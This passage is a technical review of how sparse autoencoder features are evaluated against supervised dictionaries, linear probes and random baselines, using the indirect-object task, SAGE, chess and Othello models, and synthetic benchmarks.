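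The supervised dictionary is less flexible than an SAE because each feature always enters with a coefficient of 1. Every sentence with the same three attribute values therefore gets the same reconstruction, even if the store or the gift differs. An SAE can adjust its coefficients to each activation and could reconstruct it more accurately, so the containment condition fails and the supervised dictionary is a reference for reconstruction rather than a strict upper bound. Makelov and colleagues consider fixed coefficients reasonable here because a name is either in the sentence or not. The supervised dictionary also has an advantage, since it receives the true attribute values of each test sentence, whereas an SAE computes its coefficients from the activation alone.

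### Do the reconstructions carry the task?

The first of three tests examines the reconstruction as a whole. For *sufficiency*, the researchers replace the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and let the model finish its computation. If $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the average logit difference of the untouched model and $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ the average with reconstructions, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{rec}}}{L_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

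For *necessity* they remove the reconstruction and keep what it missed, by setting the activation to $\mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat{a})$. If the reconstruction contained everything relevant to the task, this should hurt the model as much as replacing the activation with the overall average, an operation known as mean ablation. With $L_{\mathrm{rem}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{mean}}$ for the logit differences after these two operations,

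$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L_{\mathrm{rem}} - L_{\mathrm{mean}}|}{|L_{\mathrm{clean}} - L_{\mathrm{mean}}|}.$$

Suppose the clean logit difference is 3.3, mean ablation lowers it to 1.3, reconstructions give 3.0, and removing them gives 1.5. Sufficiency is 3.0/3.3 = 0.91 and necessity is 1 − 0.2/2.0 = 0.90. The sufficiency formula isn't scaled to give mean ablation a score of zero, so mean ablation would still score 1.3/3.3 = 0.39 even though it erases all the information about names.

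The supervised dictionaries did well on both measures. The first SAEs tested had the ordinary ReLU design with a sparsity penalty. Some, which the researchers call task SAEs, were trained only on activations from these name sentences, while others were trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The preprint describes the task SAEs as significantly worse than the supervised dictionaries, though "not catastrophically bad", and the OpenWebText SAEs as worse still.

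### Editing one variable without disturbing the others

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without separating the three variables, so the second test is to change one variable and leave the others alone. With supervised features, this takes one subtraction and one addition, as in the change from Mary to Anna above. To judge the edit, the researchers also run the model on the sentence with Anna in Mary's place, copy the activations of those heads from that run into the original run, and note the next token. *Edit accuracy* is the share of cases in which the edit produces the same next token as the copied activations.

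It is less clear how to edit with an SAE, because none of its latents is labelled "Mary". One latent might represent Mary, or several might, each firing in different contexts. An SAE could also arrange the names in a circle and give every neighbouring pair a shared latent, so that each name is identified by the two latents it activates. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs learned something closest to this last kind of code, with latents for small overlapping groups of names. A test that required one latent per name would fail such an SAE even if the SAE were useful for changing names.

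The editing test therefore ignores what the latents mean. Let $a_s$ be the activation for the original sentence and $a_t$ the activation for the sentence with the desired change. The SAE gives each of them a list of active latents, with coefficients $\alpha_i$ for $a_s$ and $\beta_i$ for $a_t$. The researchers look for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add, at most $k$ in all, that bring the first activation as close as possible to the second:

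$$\min_{R,\,A}\ \Big\| a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - a_t \Big\|^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. Checking every possible set would take too long, so they use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available change at each step.

This flexibility means an SAE could edit the attributes successfully without separating them. It could have a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes, such as "Mary, John, indirect object first". Replacing that latent with "Anna, John, indirect object first" would change Mary to Anna every time, with one removal and one addition. Covering all the names this way would take about 93,000 latents, far more than any SAE in the study had, but a smaller SAE could cover some of them.

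To close the loophole, the researchers also measure how much of the activation an edit throws away. Each latent in a reconstruction has a weight

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{z_i\, d_i \cdot (\hat{a} - b_{\mathrm{dec}})}{\|\hat{a} - b_{\mathrm{dec}}\|^2},$$

where $z_i$ is its coefficient. The weights of all the active latents add up to 1, and the *edit magnitude* is the total weight of those removed. In the invented example, the reconstruction minus the overall average is $(2.5, 1.5)$, with a squared length of 8.5. Mary's feature has a weight of $(2 \times 2.5)/8.5 = 0.59$, John's has 0.18 and the order feature has 0.24. The supervised edit removes 0.59 of the reconstruction, while the SAE with a latent for every combination removes all of it. A good dictionary combines high edit accuracy with a low edit magnitude.

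To match the supervised edit, the main comparison allows one latent to be removed and one added. The two edits are still not quite comparable, because the search over latents uses the real target activation and can choose different latents for every sentence, while the supervised edit uses only the labels. In a stricter variant, the researchers pick latents by how well those latents predict the attribute values involved, such as "the indirect object is Mary".

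This test also works poorly for some attributes. If the subject changes from John to Paul, the right answer is still Mary, so an unedited model usually gives the same answer as the real replacement would. The floor is then so close to the ceiling that noise hides the difference between SAEs and supervised features. The main editing comparison in the published version covers one edit of the indirect object and five of the name order, at different places in the model, so most of the evidence on editing concerns name order, which has only two possible values.

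### Matching latents to descriptions

The third test is whether individual latents have a clear meaning. The researchers compare the sentences that activate a latent with a fixed list of descriptions, such as "the indirect object is Mary", "the subject is John and comes first" or a union of up to ten names, and keep the description with the highest F1. They have to limit the list in advance because "the sentences that activate this latent" would always match perfectly. An F1 above 0.8, the study's usual threshold, means that precision and recall are both at least 0.67.

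This test also identifies the latents for whole combinations. The latent for "Mary, John, indirect object first" would have perfect precision as a detector of Mary, but it would fire on only one of the 430 combinations in which Mary is the indirect object, so its F1 would be below 0.005.

Supervised features get an F1 of 1 by construction, so that score can't serve as a ceiling here. The researchers instead tested the features by checking how pairs of them contribute to attention scores, the numbers that determine which tokens a head reads from. Most pairs contributed almost nothing, and the others largely matched the known mechanism. Unexpectedly, a name mover head in layer 10 suppressed attention to the indirect object as well as to the subject.

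Many SAE latents, including some from SAEs trained on general text, had descriptions with an F1 above 0.8. For task SAEs, removing every latent that scored below 0.6 often preserved much of the model's task performance. One latent matched a group of 23 names, most beginning with E, with an F1 of 0.86. On ordinary web text, it fired just before words beginning with E. Its meaning seems clear, but initial letters are not among the three attributes.

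### How the conclusion changed

In the preprint, supervised edits of the indirect object and the name order agreed with the real replacement more than 80% of the time. Task SAEs could change the name order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. However, they needed more changes than the supervised dictionary, and their most successful edits removed more of the activation. SAEs trained on general text often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and some of these edits discarded nearly the whole reconstruction.

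The researchers also trained task SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values, so these SAEs had to describe each activation as a sum of random directions. They gave much less control than ordinary task SAEs, so the directions that ordinary task SAEs learn do contain useful information about the task. Korznikov and colleagues later found only a small gap between ordinary and nearly random SAEs at detecting concepts, which suggests that editing can be a better way to tell them apart. However, SAEs trained on general text gave no more control than the task SAEs with random directions.

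A few months later, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) tested newer SAE designs and a simple rule for choosing SAEs that were good at editing. The designs were TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Both generally beat the ordinary design. According to the abstract, TopK SAEs could "almost match" supervised features in edit quality, a slightly weaker claim than the title's. The published version of the original study reports the same pattern. When one latent was removed and one added, ordinary SAEs were markedly worse than supervised features, while gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive. The result was strongest when the search could choose any active latents.

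The training recipe introduced with the new designs is probably not the main reason they did better, since ordinary SAEs went through a similar search over training settings and still did worse. One possible reason is that ordinary SAEs, unlike TopK SAEs, have a sparsity penalty that pushes every coefficient towards zero. Swapping one latent for another may therefore move the activation less than the real difference between two names.

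The result shows that training without labels can produce latents that separate known variables about as well as supervised features do, but under conditions that already reflect knowledge of the task. The competitive SAEs were trained on sentences from two templates, in which names and their order account for much of the variation. The TopK SAEs in the main comparison had exactly three active latents per activation, a number chosen to match the three supervised features. Someone applying an SAE to a model they do not understand would not know how many variables to expect.

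Two smaller experiments help separate the effects of SAE design from those of training data. In the first, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17" and has to continue with a later year. With ordinary SAEs trained on this task, exchanging two latents gave the same prediction as the real replacement 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. An ordinary SAE can therefore be enough when the training data is narrow and only one variable has to change.

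The second experiment used TopK SAEs trained on general data, namely the same children's stories that the small model had learned from. Each test sentence describes a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport, and ends with "really loved both". When the researchers replaced the activation with a real activation for another animal, the model ranked the new animal above five alternatives in 77% of cases. Edits using supervised features achieved this in 73% of cases. Changing two to eight latents of the TopK SAEs did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised features. These SAEs had 32 or 64 active latents per activation, so the information about an animal could have been spread over more latents than the test allowed. Still, the newer SAE design did not close the gap when it had to represent general text.

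### Variables that SAEs overlook

Even task SAEs can miss a variable that the activations contain. In the layer-10 name mover head, the query vector, which determines where the head attends, contains the names of both the indirect object and the subject. Erasing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on this vector with many settings and counted the names for which some latent reached an F1 of 0.5. The best SAEs had such latents for about 85% of the indirect-object names but only 10% of the subject names. The largest SAEs had 8,192 latents and the supervised dictionary needs only 434 features, so the SAEs did not miss the subject names for lack of room.

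The supervised dictionary pointed to an explanation. The features for indirect objects are slightly longer on average than those for subjects, and leaving out a longer vector costs an SAE more reconstruction error. To test this idea, the researchers subtracted a fraction $\alpha$ of the indirect-object feature from each activation:

$$a_\alpha = a - \alpha\, u_{\mathrm{IO}}.$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, more subject names had their own latent. The researchers call this *feature occlusion*. They reproduced it with random vectors of the same average lengths, but with these vectors the effect faded when they accepted latents with a lower F1.

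The name order had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs spread it over ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small group of sentences with no obvious meaning. To check whether this could be a failure of training, the researchers looked for the best possible solution in a simpler case. They took two clusters of points in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with $|\mu| = 2$. A dictionary of 1,000 latents pointing in random directions drawn from the same data achieved a lower loss than the natural dictionary of two latents, one for each cluster, whatever the strength of the sparsity penalty. More training data would not change this, because the loss itself favours the larger dictionary. As the researchers point out, such an SAE may have met its own objective. The variable that people find natural may not be part of the sparsest accurate description of the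 activations.

### Extending the method to larger models

The original method works only if someone has already traced the task through the network, and it needs a separate SAE for every kind of activation at every relevant head. *SAGE* removes both requirements.

To find where a model uses an attribute, the SAGE researchers take 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute. For each connection between two attention heads, they estimate how much the logit difference $L$ would change if the connection carried the signal $e'$ from the second prompt instead of $e$ from the first:

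$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla L(e) + \nabla L(e')\big).$$

The gradients $\nabla L$ measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the signal. An important connection can be missed if the output is flat around one prompt, so the researchers average the gradients from both prompts to reduce this risk. One forward and backward pass per prompt covers every connection in the model, so they don't have to test each one individually. They keep the 300 strongest connections in small models and 1,600 in Gemma-2-2B. They then replace the signals with their averages to check that these connections affect the output, and drop groups with a weak effect.

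They compute the supervised features by least squares from 10,000 prompts. In addition, they fit the strength of each feature separately for every activation, which relaxes the assumption of fixed coefficients. If the features for a prompt's attribute values form the columns of a matrix $V$, the best strengths for an activation $a$ (measured from the overall average) are

$$\lambda = (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top a.$$

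The method reuses existing SAEs for the *residual stream*, the running total to which every attention head adds its output. To describe one head's output, it takes the latents active in the residual stream and keeps those whose directions align with that output at least as well as the average active latent. It then fits new coefficients by least squares. This saves a lot of training but changes what the comparison measures. The new coefficients may reconstruct the output better than the SAE's own would, but one head's output is a small part of the residual stream, and an SAE trained on the total may not capture it well.

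The sufficiency score differs as well, because SAGE uses mean ablation as a floor:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{|L_{\mathrm{rec}} - L_{\mathrm{mean}}|}{|L_{\mathrm{clean}} - L_{\mathrm{mean}}|}.$$

With the invented figures from before, this gives (3.0 − 1.3)/2.0 = 0.85 instead of 0.91, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. A drawback of the absolute value is that a reconstruction that pushes the logit difference *below* the level of mean ablation also gets a positive score.

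On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, with ten names, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.95 on sufficiency and necessity and succeeded in more than 90% of edits. Two SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, fell short of them on both tests. For the subject and the name order, even 16 edits had little effect on the model's predictions. The larger SAE did improve on one group of connections for the indirect object. The results agree with the earlier finding for SAEs trained on general text, although the researchers had not specified which heads the method should examine.

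Supervised edits of the subject rarely changed the answer in the original study, but in SAGE some of them made the model predict a general word such as "the". The researchers suggest that these edits weakened the signal that suppresses the repeated name instead of replacing it with a signal for another name. The automatic search had selected different heads from the ones Makelov and colleagues edited, so editing the same attribute could have a different effect.

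SAGE's second task tests induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The model is given a sequence of tokens containing two names, then part of the sequence again, and has to predict the next name. The researchers compared GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on this task. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on sufficiency and necessity in all three models, and more than 80% of their edits succeeded. The SAEs did worse throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, using the SAEs to edit the name to be predicted never succeeded with no latents changed and succeeded in 40–50% of cases with 16 changed.

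Larger SAEs usually did better. With the fewest edits, the Gemma SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases and the one with 16,000 in about 5%. The SAGE researchers conclude that the larger SAE has latents closer to the features for individual names. That is plausible, but they report the number of edits and not their magnitude, so the loophole in the editing test applies again. Ten names allow only 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 combinations of two names and their order, and a larger dictionary has more room for latents that stand for several attributes at once. Swapping such latents would also raise the success rate.

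## How much is recovered where the true features are known?

Supervised dictionaries and *SAGE* need someone to name a task's variables first. In a board game, the rules already define them. A short program can compute which piece is on each square after any sequence of chess moves, so every activation has hundreds of exact labels. With synthetic data, researchers build the activations, so they know every direction in them.

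### Chess and Othello as test beds

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* uses two small language models, each with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier work had shown that linear probes can recover the board position from either model's activations. The probes work only if the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is, such as "my knight" rather than "the white knight".

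A *board-state property* is a function $g$ that takes a board and returns 1 or 0, for example 1 if a knight of mine is on f3. Chess has 768 such properties, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128, because each square can hold my disc or the opponent's. For each game, the researchers trained more than 500 SAEs with 4,096 or 8,192 latents on the activations after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways.

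### Coverage and board reconstruction

*Coverage* measures whether each property has a latent of its own. Latent $i$ counts as firing on activation $a$ when its value $f_i(a)$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it ever takes:

$$\phi_{i,t}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(a) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For each property in a set $G$, the researchers find the latent and threshold with the highest F1, then average these F1 scores:

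$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

*Board reconstruction* uses many latents together. On 1,000 games, the researchers list for each property all the latents that predict it with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they declare the property present whenever any latent on its list fires:

$$P_g(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{i,t}(a) = 1 \text{ for any latent } i \text{ on the list for } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

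The score compares each predicted board $P(a)$ with the real one and averages over the test positions $D$, leaving out empty squares:

$$\text{reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{a \in D} \max_t F_1(P(a);\, \text{board}(a)).$$

The two measures can give very different scores. Suppose my knight is on f3 in 100 test positions, and ten latents each detect a different arrangement of pieces that includes this knight. Each latent fires on nine of the 100 positions, with no overlaps and no false alarms. Each alone has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.09, so its F1 is 0.17, which is also what the property contributes to coverage. The rule "any of the ten fires" has a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95.

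### One ceiling and two verdicts

The table shows the best scores for piece positions. The floor comes from SAEs trained on a copy of each model with random weights.

| Game and measure | Floor | Best SAE | Linear probe | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 43% |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 87% |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 35% |
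| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 96% |

For example, the recovery score for chess coverage is (0.48 − 0.11)/(0.98 − 0.11) = 0.43. The SAEs recovered less than half of what the probe did by this measure, but nearly all of it by the other measure.

The researchers explain that many latents detect a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. As in the invented example, such latents are poor detectors of any one square but jointly cover the board. So the SAEs kept most of the information about piece positions, but they mostly did not divide it into one latent per piece and square. Coverage is therefore the more useful measure for anyone looking for a single latent for a knight on f3. Reconstruction can also be lower than coverage. For whether the player can give check, the best coverage is 0.54 and the best reconstruction only 0.27, because few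 latents are precise enough to make the list.

The probe is also a better ceiling for coverage than for reconstruction, because the best linear classifier limits how well a single thresholded latent can do, but not how well a rule combining several can do. Reconstruction also depends on the labels that determine what each latent stands for, so the 87% and 96% are partly due to those labels. The study compares the probe's single F1 per concept with both SAE measures, although coverage weights every property equally and reconstruction does not.

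The Othello coverage figure has a more serious problem. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the study's scoring suite and found that it counts three properties per square in the denominator (mine, the opponent's and empty) but never scores the empty ones. Only 128 of the 192 properties can contribute, so a perfect SAE would score 0.667. They left their own values uncorrected for comparability with the original study, which implies that the original figures have the same limit.

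If so, both SAE scores need multiplying by 1.5, giving 0.78 for the best SAE and 0.41 for the floor. The recovery score becomes (0.78 − 0.41)/(0.99 − 0.41), or 64% instead of 35%. A rough check supports the correction. The number of discs grows from 4 to 64 during a game, so each player's discs occupy about 27% of squares on average. A latent that always fired would therefore detect one player's discs with an F1 of about 2 × 0.27/1.27 = 0.42, close to the corrected floor.

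The chess figures are uncertain too. An appendix to the original study lists the best SAE scores for piece positions as 0.41 and 0.67 instead of 0.48 and 0.85, without explaining the difference. With the appendix's figures, the recovery scores would be 34% and 68%. All of these scores also come from the best of several hundred SAEs. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on Othello, each with roughly 220 active latents. Reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, while a linear probe classified 99.4% of squares correctly.

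### What a probe finds in an untrained network

A probe learns from labels, so it can exploit simple cues in the text that any network would pass on. To see how much this matters, the board-game researchers also trained probes on the chess model with random weights. For piece positions, the probe's F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.26, so most of the ceiling depends on what the model had learned. For other concepts, the probe on the random network did fairly well in some cases and very badly in others:

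| Concept | Probe, trained model | Probe, random model | SAE coverage, trained model | SAE coverage, random model | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 43% |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 49% |
| *En passant* capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93% |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 51% |
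| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 5% |

Castling has its own symbol in chess notation, and a player is more likely to have lost the queen late in the game. The random network preserves both cues. An *en passant* capture is legal only for one move after a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn. Neither the probe nor the SAE could detect this condition in the random network. The SAE's raw score is higher for the queen than for *en passant*, but almost all of the queen score could be obtained without a trained model.

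In the last row, the SAE on the random model scores higher than the probe on the same model (0.52 to 0.19), probably because of the threshold. Coverage uses the threshold that gives the best F1, and a detector that always fires gets an F1 of 0.52 if the concept is present in 35% of positions. A probe trained by logistic regression may hardly ever fire when its inputs carry little information about the concept, which gives it a low F1.

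The probe's score on a random model indicates how much the concept depends on training, and it is better to report this score beside the ceiling than to subtract it. For piece positions, subtraction would leave the probe with a gain of 0.98 − 0.26 = 0.72, while SAE reconstruction gained 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84, so the SAE would have recovered 117% of what there was to recover. The SAE's gain looks larger because the SAE on the random network missed nearly all of the information that the probe could read there.

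The choice of labels also affects the floor. The researchers left out chess pieces still on their starting squares, because early in a game one can guess these from how far the text has run. To show the effect, they tested an SAE on the model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board. The SAE's reconstruction score was 0.01 without the starting squares and 0.52 with them. A linear probe's score rose only from 0.98 to 0.99, so a ceiling near 1 does not show whether the labels are easy.

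### Random networks in language

In language, SAEs on random networks can look almost as good as SAEs on trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the models in three ways:

- They used the weights that the models had before training.
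- They replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance.
- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters and leaves the network.

They then ran the automatic-explanation test on 100 latents per SAE. The scores from trained and random networks overlapped for the largest Pythia model but differed more in small models. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token no longer had a consistent vector. The explanations then did little better than chance, which shows that the test can detect a lack of structure.

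In random networks, the latents tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, whereas in trained networks they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to explain, so it gets a high score even if the network has computed nothing of interest.

Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because language is naturally sparse in a way that matches meaning. Most concepts come up rarely in text, while a useful chess concept need not be rare. The chess results suggest a second reason, since the random network did well on labels with a cue in the text and badly on labels that require following the whole game, as most piece positions do. Many labels used with language models, such as the language of a text, are easy to guess from a few words, so a random network should score well on them.

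### Random dictionaries

An SAE's score on a random network shows how much of the recovery comes from the text and the network's architecture. A dictionary of random directions, applied to the *trained* network, shows how much comes from searching through thousands of arbitrary latents, and this is the baseline needed to judge the SAE. The board-game study used only the random network, so its recovery scores include anything that a search through 8,192 random directions in the trained model would also have found.

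Korznikov and colleagues built several kinds of random dictionaries. In one, the decoder's directions stay fixed at random values while the encoder learns. In another, the encoder's directions stay fixed, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. In the mildest version, the decoder's directions can move slightly from their random starting values. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch of activations. Detection is the accuracy of the best single latent. Editing measures how well one can change a fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

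| SAE | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder held near random values | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For detection, the random encoder is the better floor, since SAEs with random decoders still learn when to fire. Ordinary SAEs score 0.08 above the random encoder, but only 0.03 above SAEs with random decoders. For editing, the decoder's directions also matter, and fixing them at random values lowers the score considerably.

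The number of latents helps explain why random encoders get as far as 0.64. These SAEs have 73,728, and among that many random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given concept direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. In the Gaussian model used earlier to study fitted probes, a direction at angle $\theta$ to the concept has an accuracy of $\Phi(|\mu|\cos\theta)$. For a strong concept with $|\mu| = 4$, the ideal ceiling is above 0.999 and the best random direction reaches $\Phi(0.36) = 0.64$. Real activations are messier than this model, but the calculation shows why the floor should come from a search over as many latents as the SAE has.

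Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines "match" ordinary SAEs, which is a slight overstatement. Across two models and three layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so real differences could easily have gone undetected in the rest. In a later layer of Gemma, ordinary SAEs scored 0.81 on detection, compared with 0.72 for random encoders. The researchers recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design report its lead over the random versions separately for each test.

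### Activations built from known features

Even with exact labels, a chess model leaves one doubt. It may not represent the board with one direction per piece and square, in which case low coverage is not the SAE's fault. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by constructing the activations in their benchmark from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i d_i + b.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant offset. Most strengths are zero, with about 34 features active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a power law, so a few features are very common and many are rare.

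*Superposition* follows from having more features than dimensions. The researchers draw random directions for the features and adjust them to reduce the overlaps, but each feature's largest cosine with any other still averages 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to overlap this much.

For *correlation*, they draw a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature and activate the feature if

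$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is how often it should fire. Correlated numbers then produce features that fire together. For example, two independent features that each fire 5% of the time will coincide in 0.25% of samples, but if their underlying numbers have a correlation of 0.5, they coincide in about 1.2%. To avoid storing a correlation for every pair, the researchers give each feature random loadings on 25 shared factors, collected in a matrix $F$, and use

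$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ brings each variance up to 1. The loadings have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the typical correlation between two features is only about $0.1^2 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.05$.

Most of the dependence therefore comes from the *hierarchy*, which arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees where each parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of each parent can be active at a time, and a strongly active parent makes its child stronger.

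### How the SAEs compared with probes

The researchers trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They matched every latent to the feature with the most similar direction and computed its F1 as a detector of that feature. In Matryoshka SAEs, smaller groups of latents within the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation alone, which encourages the SAE to learn general concepts first. These SAEs had the highest average F1, about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes on the same activations averaged an F1 of 0.974 and an AUROC of 0.9999.

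A typical feature is active in only 0.2% of samples, so a detector that always fires would have an F1 near zero. With zero as the floor, the recovery score is 0.88/0.974, or about 90%. However, the probe average is over the 4,096 most common features, while the SAE average is over latents. A feature that no latent resembles therefore doesn't lower the SAE's score, and at least three quarters of the features have no latent of their own. An average over features, like coverage in the board games, would be much lower. Part of the gap between the SAE and the probes may be due to thresholds, though, because the researchers tuned each probe's threshold for F1 but counted a latent as firing at any value above zero.

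The probes' near-perfect AUROC shows that a linear readout can detect these features. Each ReLU latent in an SAE also starts with a linear readout, so the SAE could in principle use the probes' weights as its encoder. Its worse performance on these features must therefore come from its training rather than the form of its encoder.

A more powerful encoder did not help. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before selecting the next, had the best reconstruction of the five designs but poor F1. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved but their F1 fell, because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had more success with an iterative encoder, but its advantage over a probe disappeared beyond about 500 concepts.

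### Why failure means more than success

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its activations are sparse sums of directions by construction, so an SAE's poor performance can't be explained by the activations lacking that structure. That explanation remains possible when an SAE does badly on a language model, whose activations may not be sparse sums of directions.

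Another defence is that 4,096 latents cannot represent 16,384 features, which pushes an SAE to merge some of them. The researchers accept this but consider it part of the problem to solve, since SAEs for language models are probably too small as well. An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that size is not the only cause. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE found only three, while a TopK SAE found 99.9%, so the directions were learnable. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43%, still well ahead of the other designs.

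A linear probe would have been a misleading ceiling in that experiment. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$ times the strength of a typical feature. Each feature is active in only 0.6% of samples, so false positives would outnumber true positives, and even the best linear detector would have an F1 of roughly 0.35. The TopK SAE learned nearly every direction without labels, so such a low F1 would not have meant that the activations had lost most of the information.

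Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence, because a real network may differ from the synthetic model in ways nobody has thought of. Some of the real network's features may not be single directions, and the benchmark's amounts of correlation and hierarchy are guesses. TopK's advantage in the synthetic experiment did not carry over to Gemma, where its random versions were again competitive with the trained one. Rankings can also change within the same benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with their own training settings and a different similarity measure, Matryoshka SAEs came last of four designs and TopK came first.

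## Do unsupervised features ever beat a probe trained on labels?

In the Gaussian example, a probe trained on only 144 labels did worse than a direction found by an unsupervised method. If real models behave the same way, SAEs should have an advantage when labels are scarce, and perhaps also when labels are wrong or come from different texts than the test examples. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such an advantage in 113 datasets and found it in a few, but not on average.

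### Probes on latents and probes on activations

Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. The test sets contain 1,945 examples on average. Most of the experiments use Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B, and take the activations from layer 20, where ordinary probes did best.

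The *SAE probes* are the logistic regressions described earlier, trained on 16 or 128 latents chosen with the labels. Only the latents come from unsupervised training. The researchers used three SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. A preliminary comparison had shown that probes improved with more latents and with SAEs that activate more latents at once. That comparison used test scores, which gave the SAE probes a slight advantage in the later experiments.

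Five kinds of classifier on the raw activations served as baselines:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' principal components, the directions in which they vary most
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a neural network with one to three hidden layers

The last three matter because a linear probe alone is not a strict ceiling for a combination of latents. Even so, logistic regression had the best test score more often than any other baseline.

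### Choosing a method by validation score

Someone with a real task would try several methods on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training, and use the one that did best. The researchers imitate this procedure and call it the "quiver of arrows". For a set of methods $M$, let $p^*(M)$ be the method with the highest validation AUROC. If $B$ contains the baselines and $S$ the SAE probes, the benefit of having SAE probes is

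$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B \cup S)\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B)\big).$$

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on the validation set and 0.90 on the test set, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. A practitioner who chooses by validation score will switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test set.

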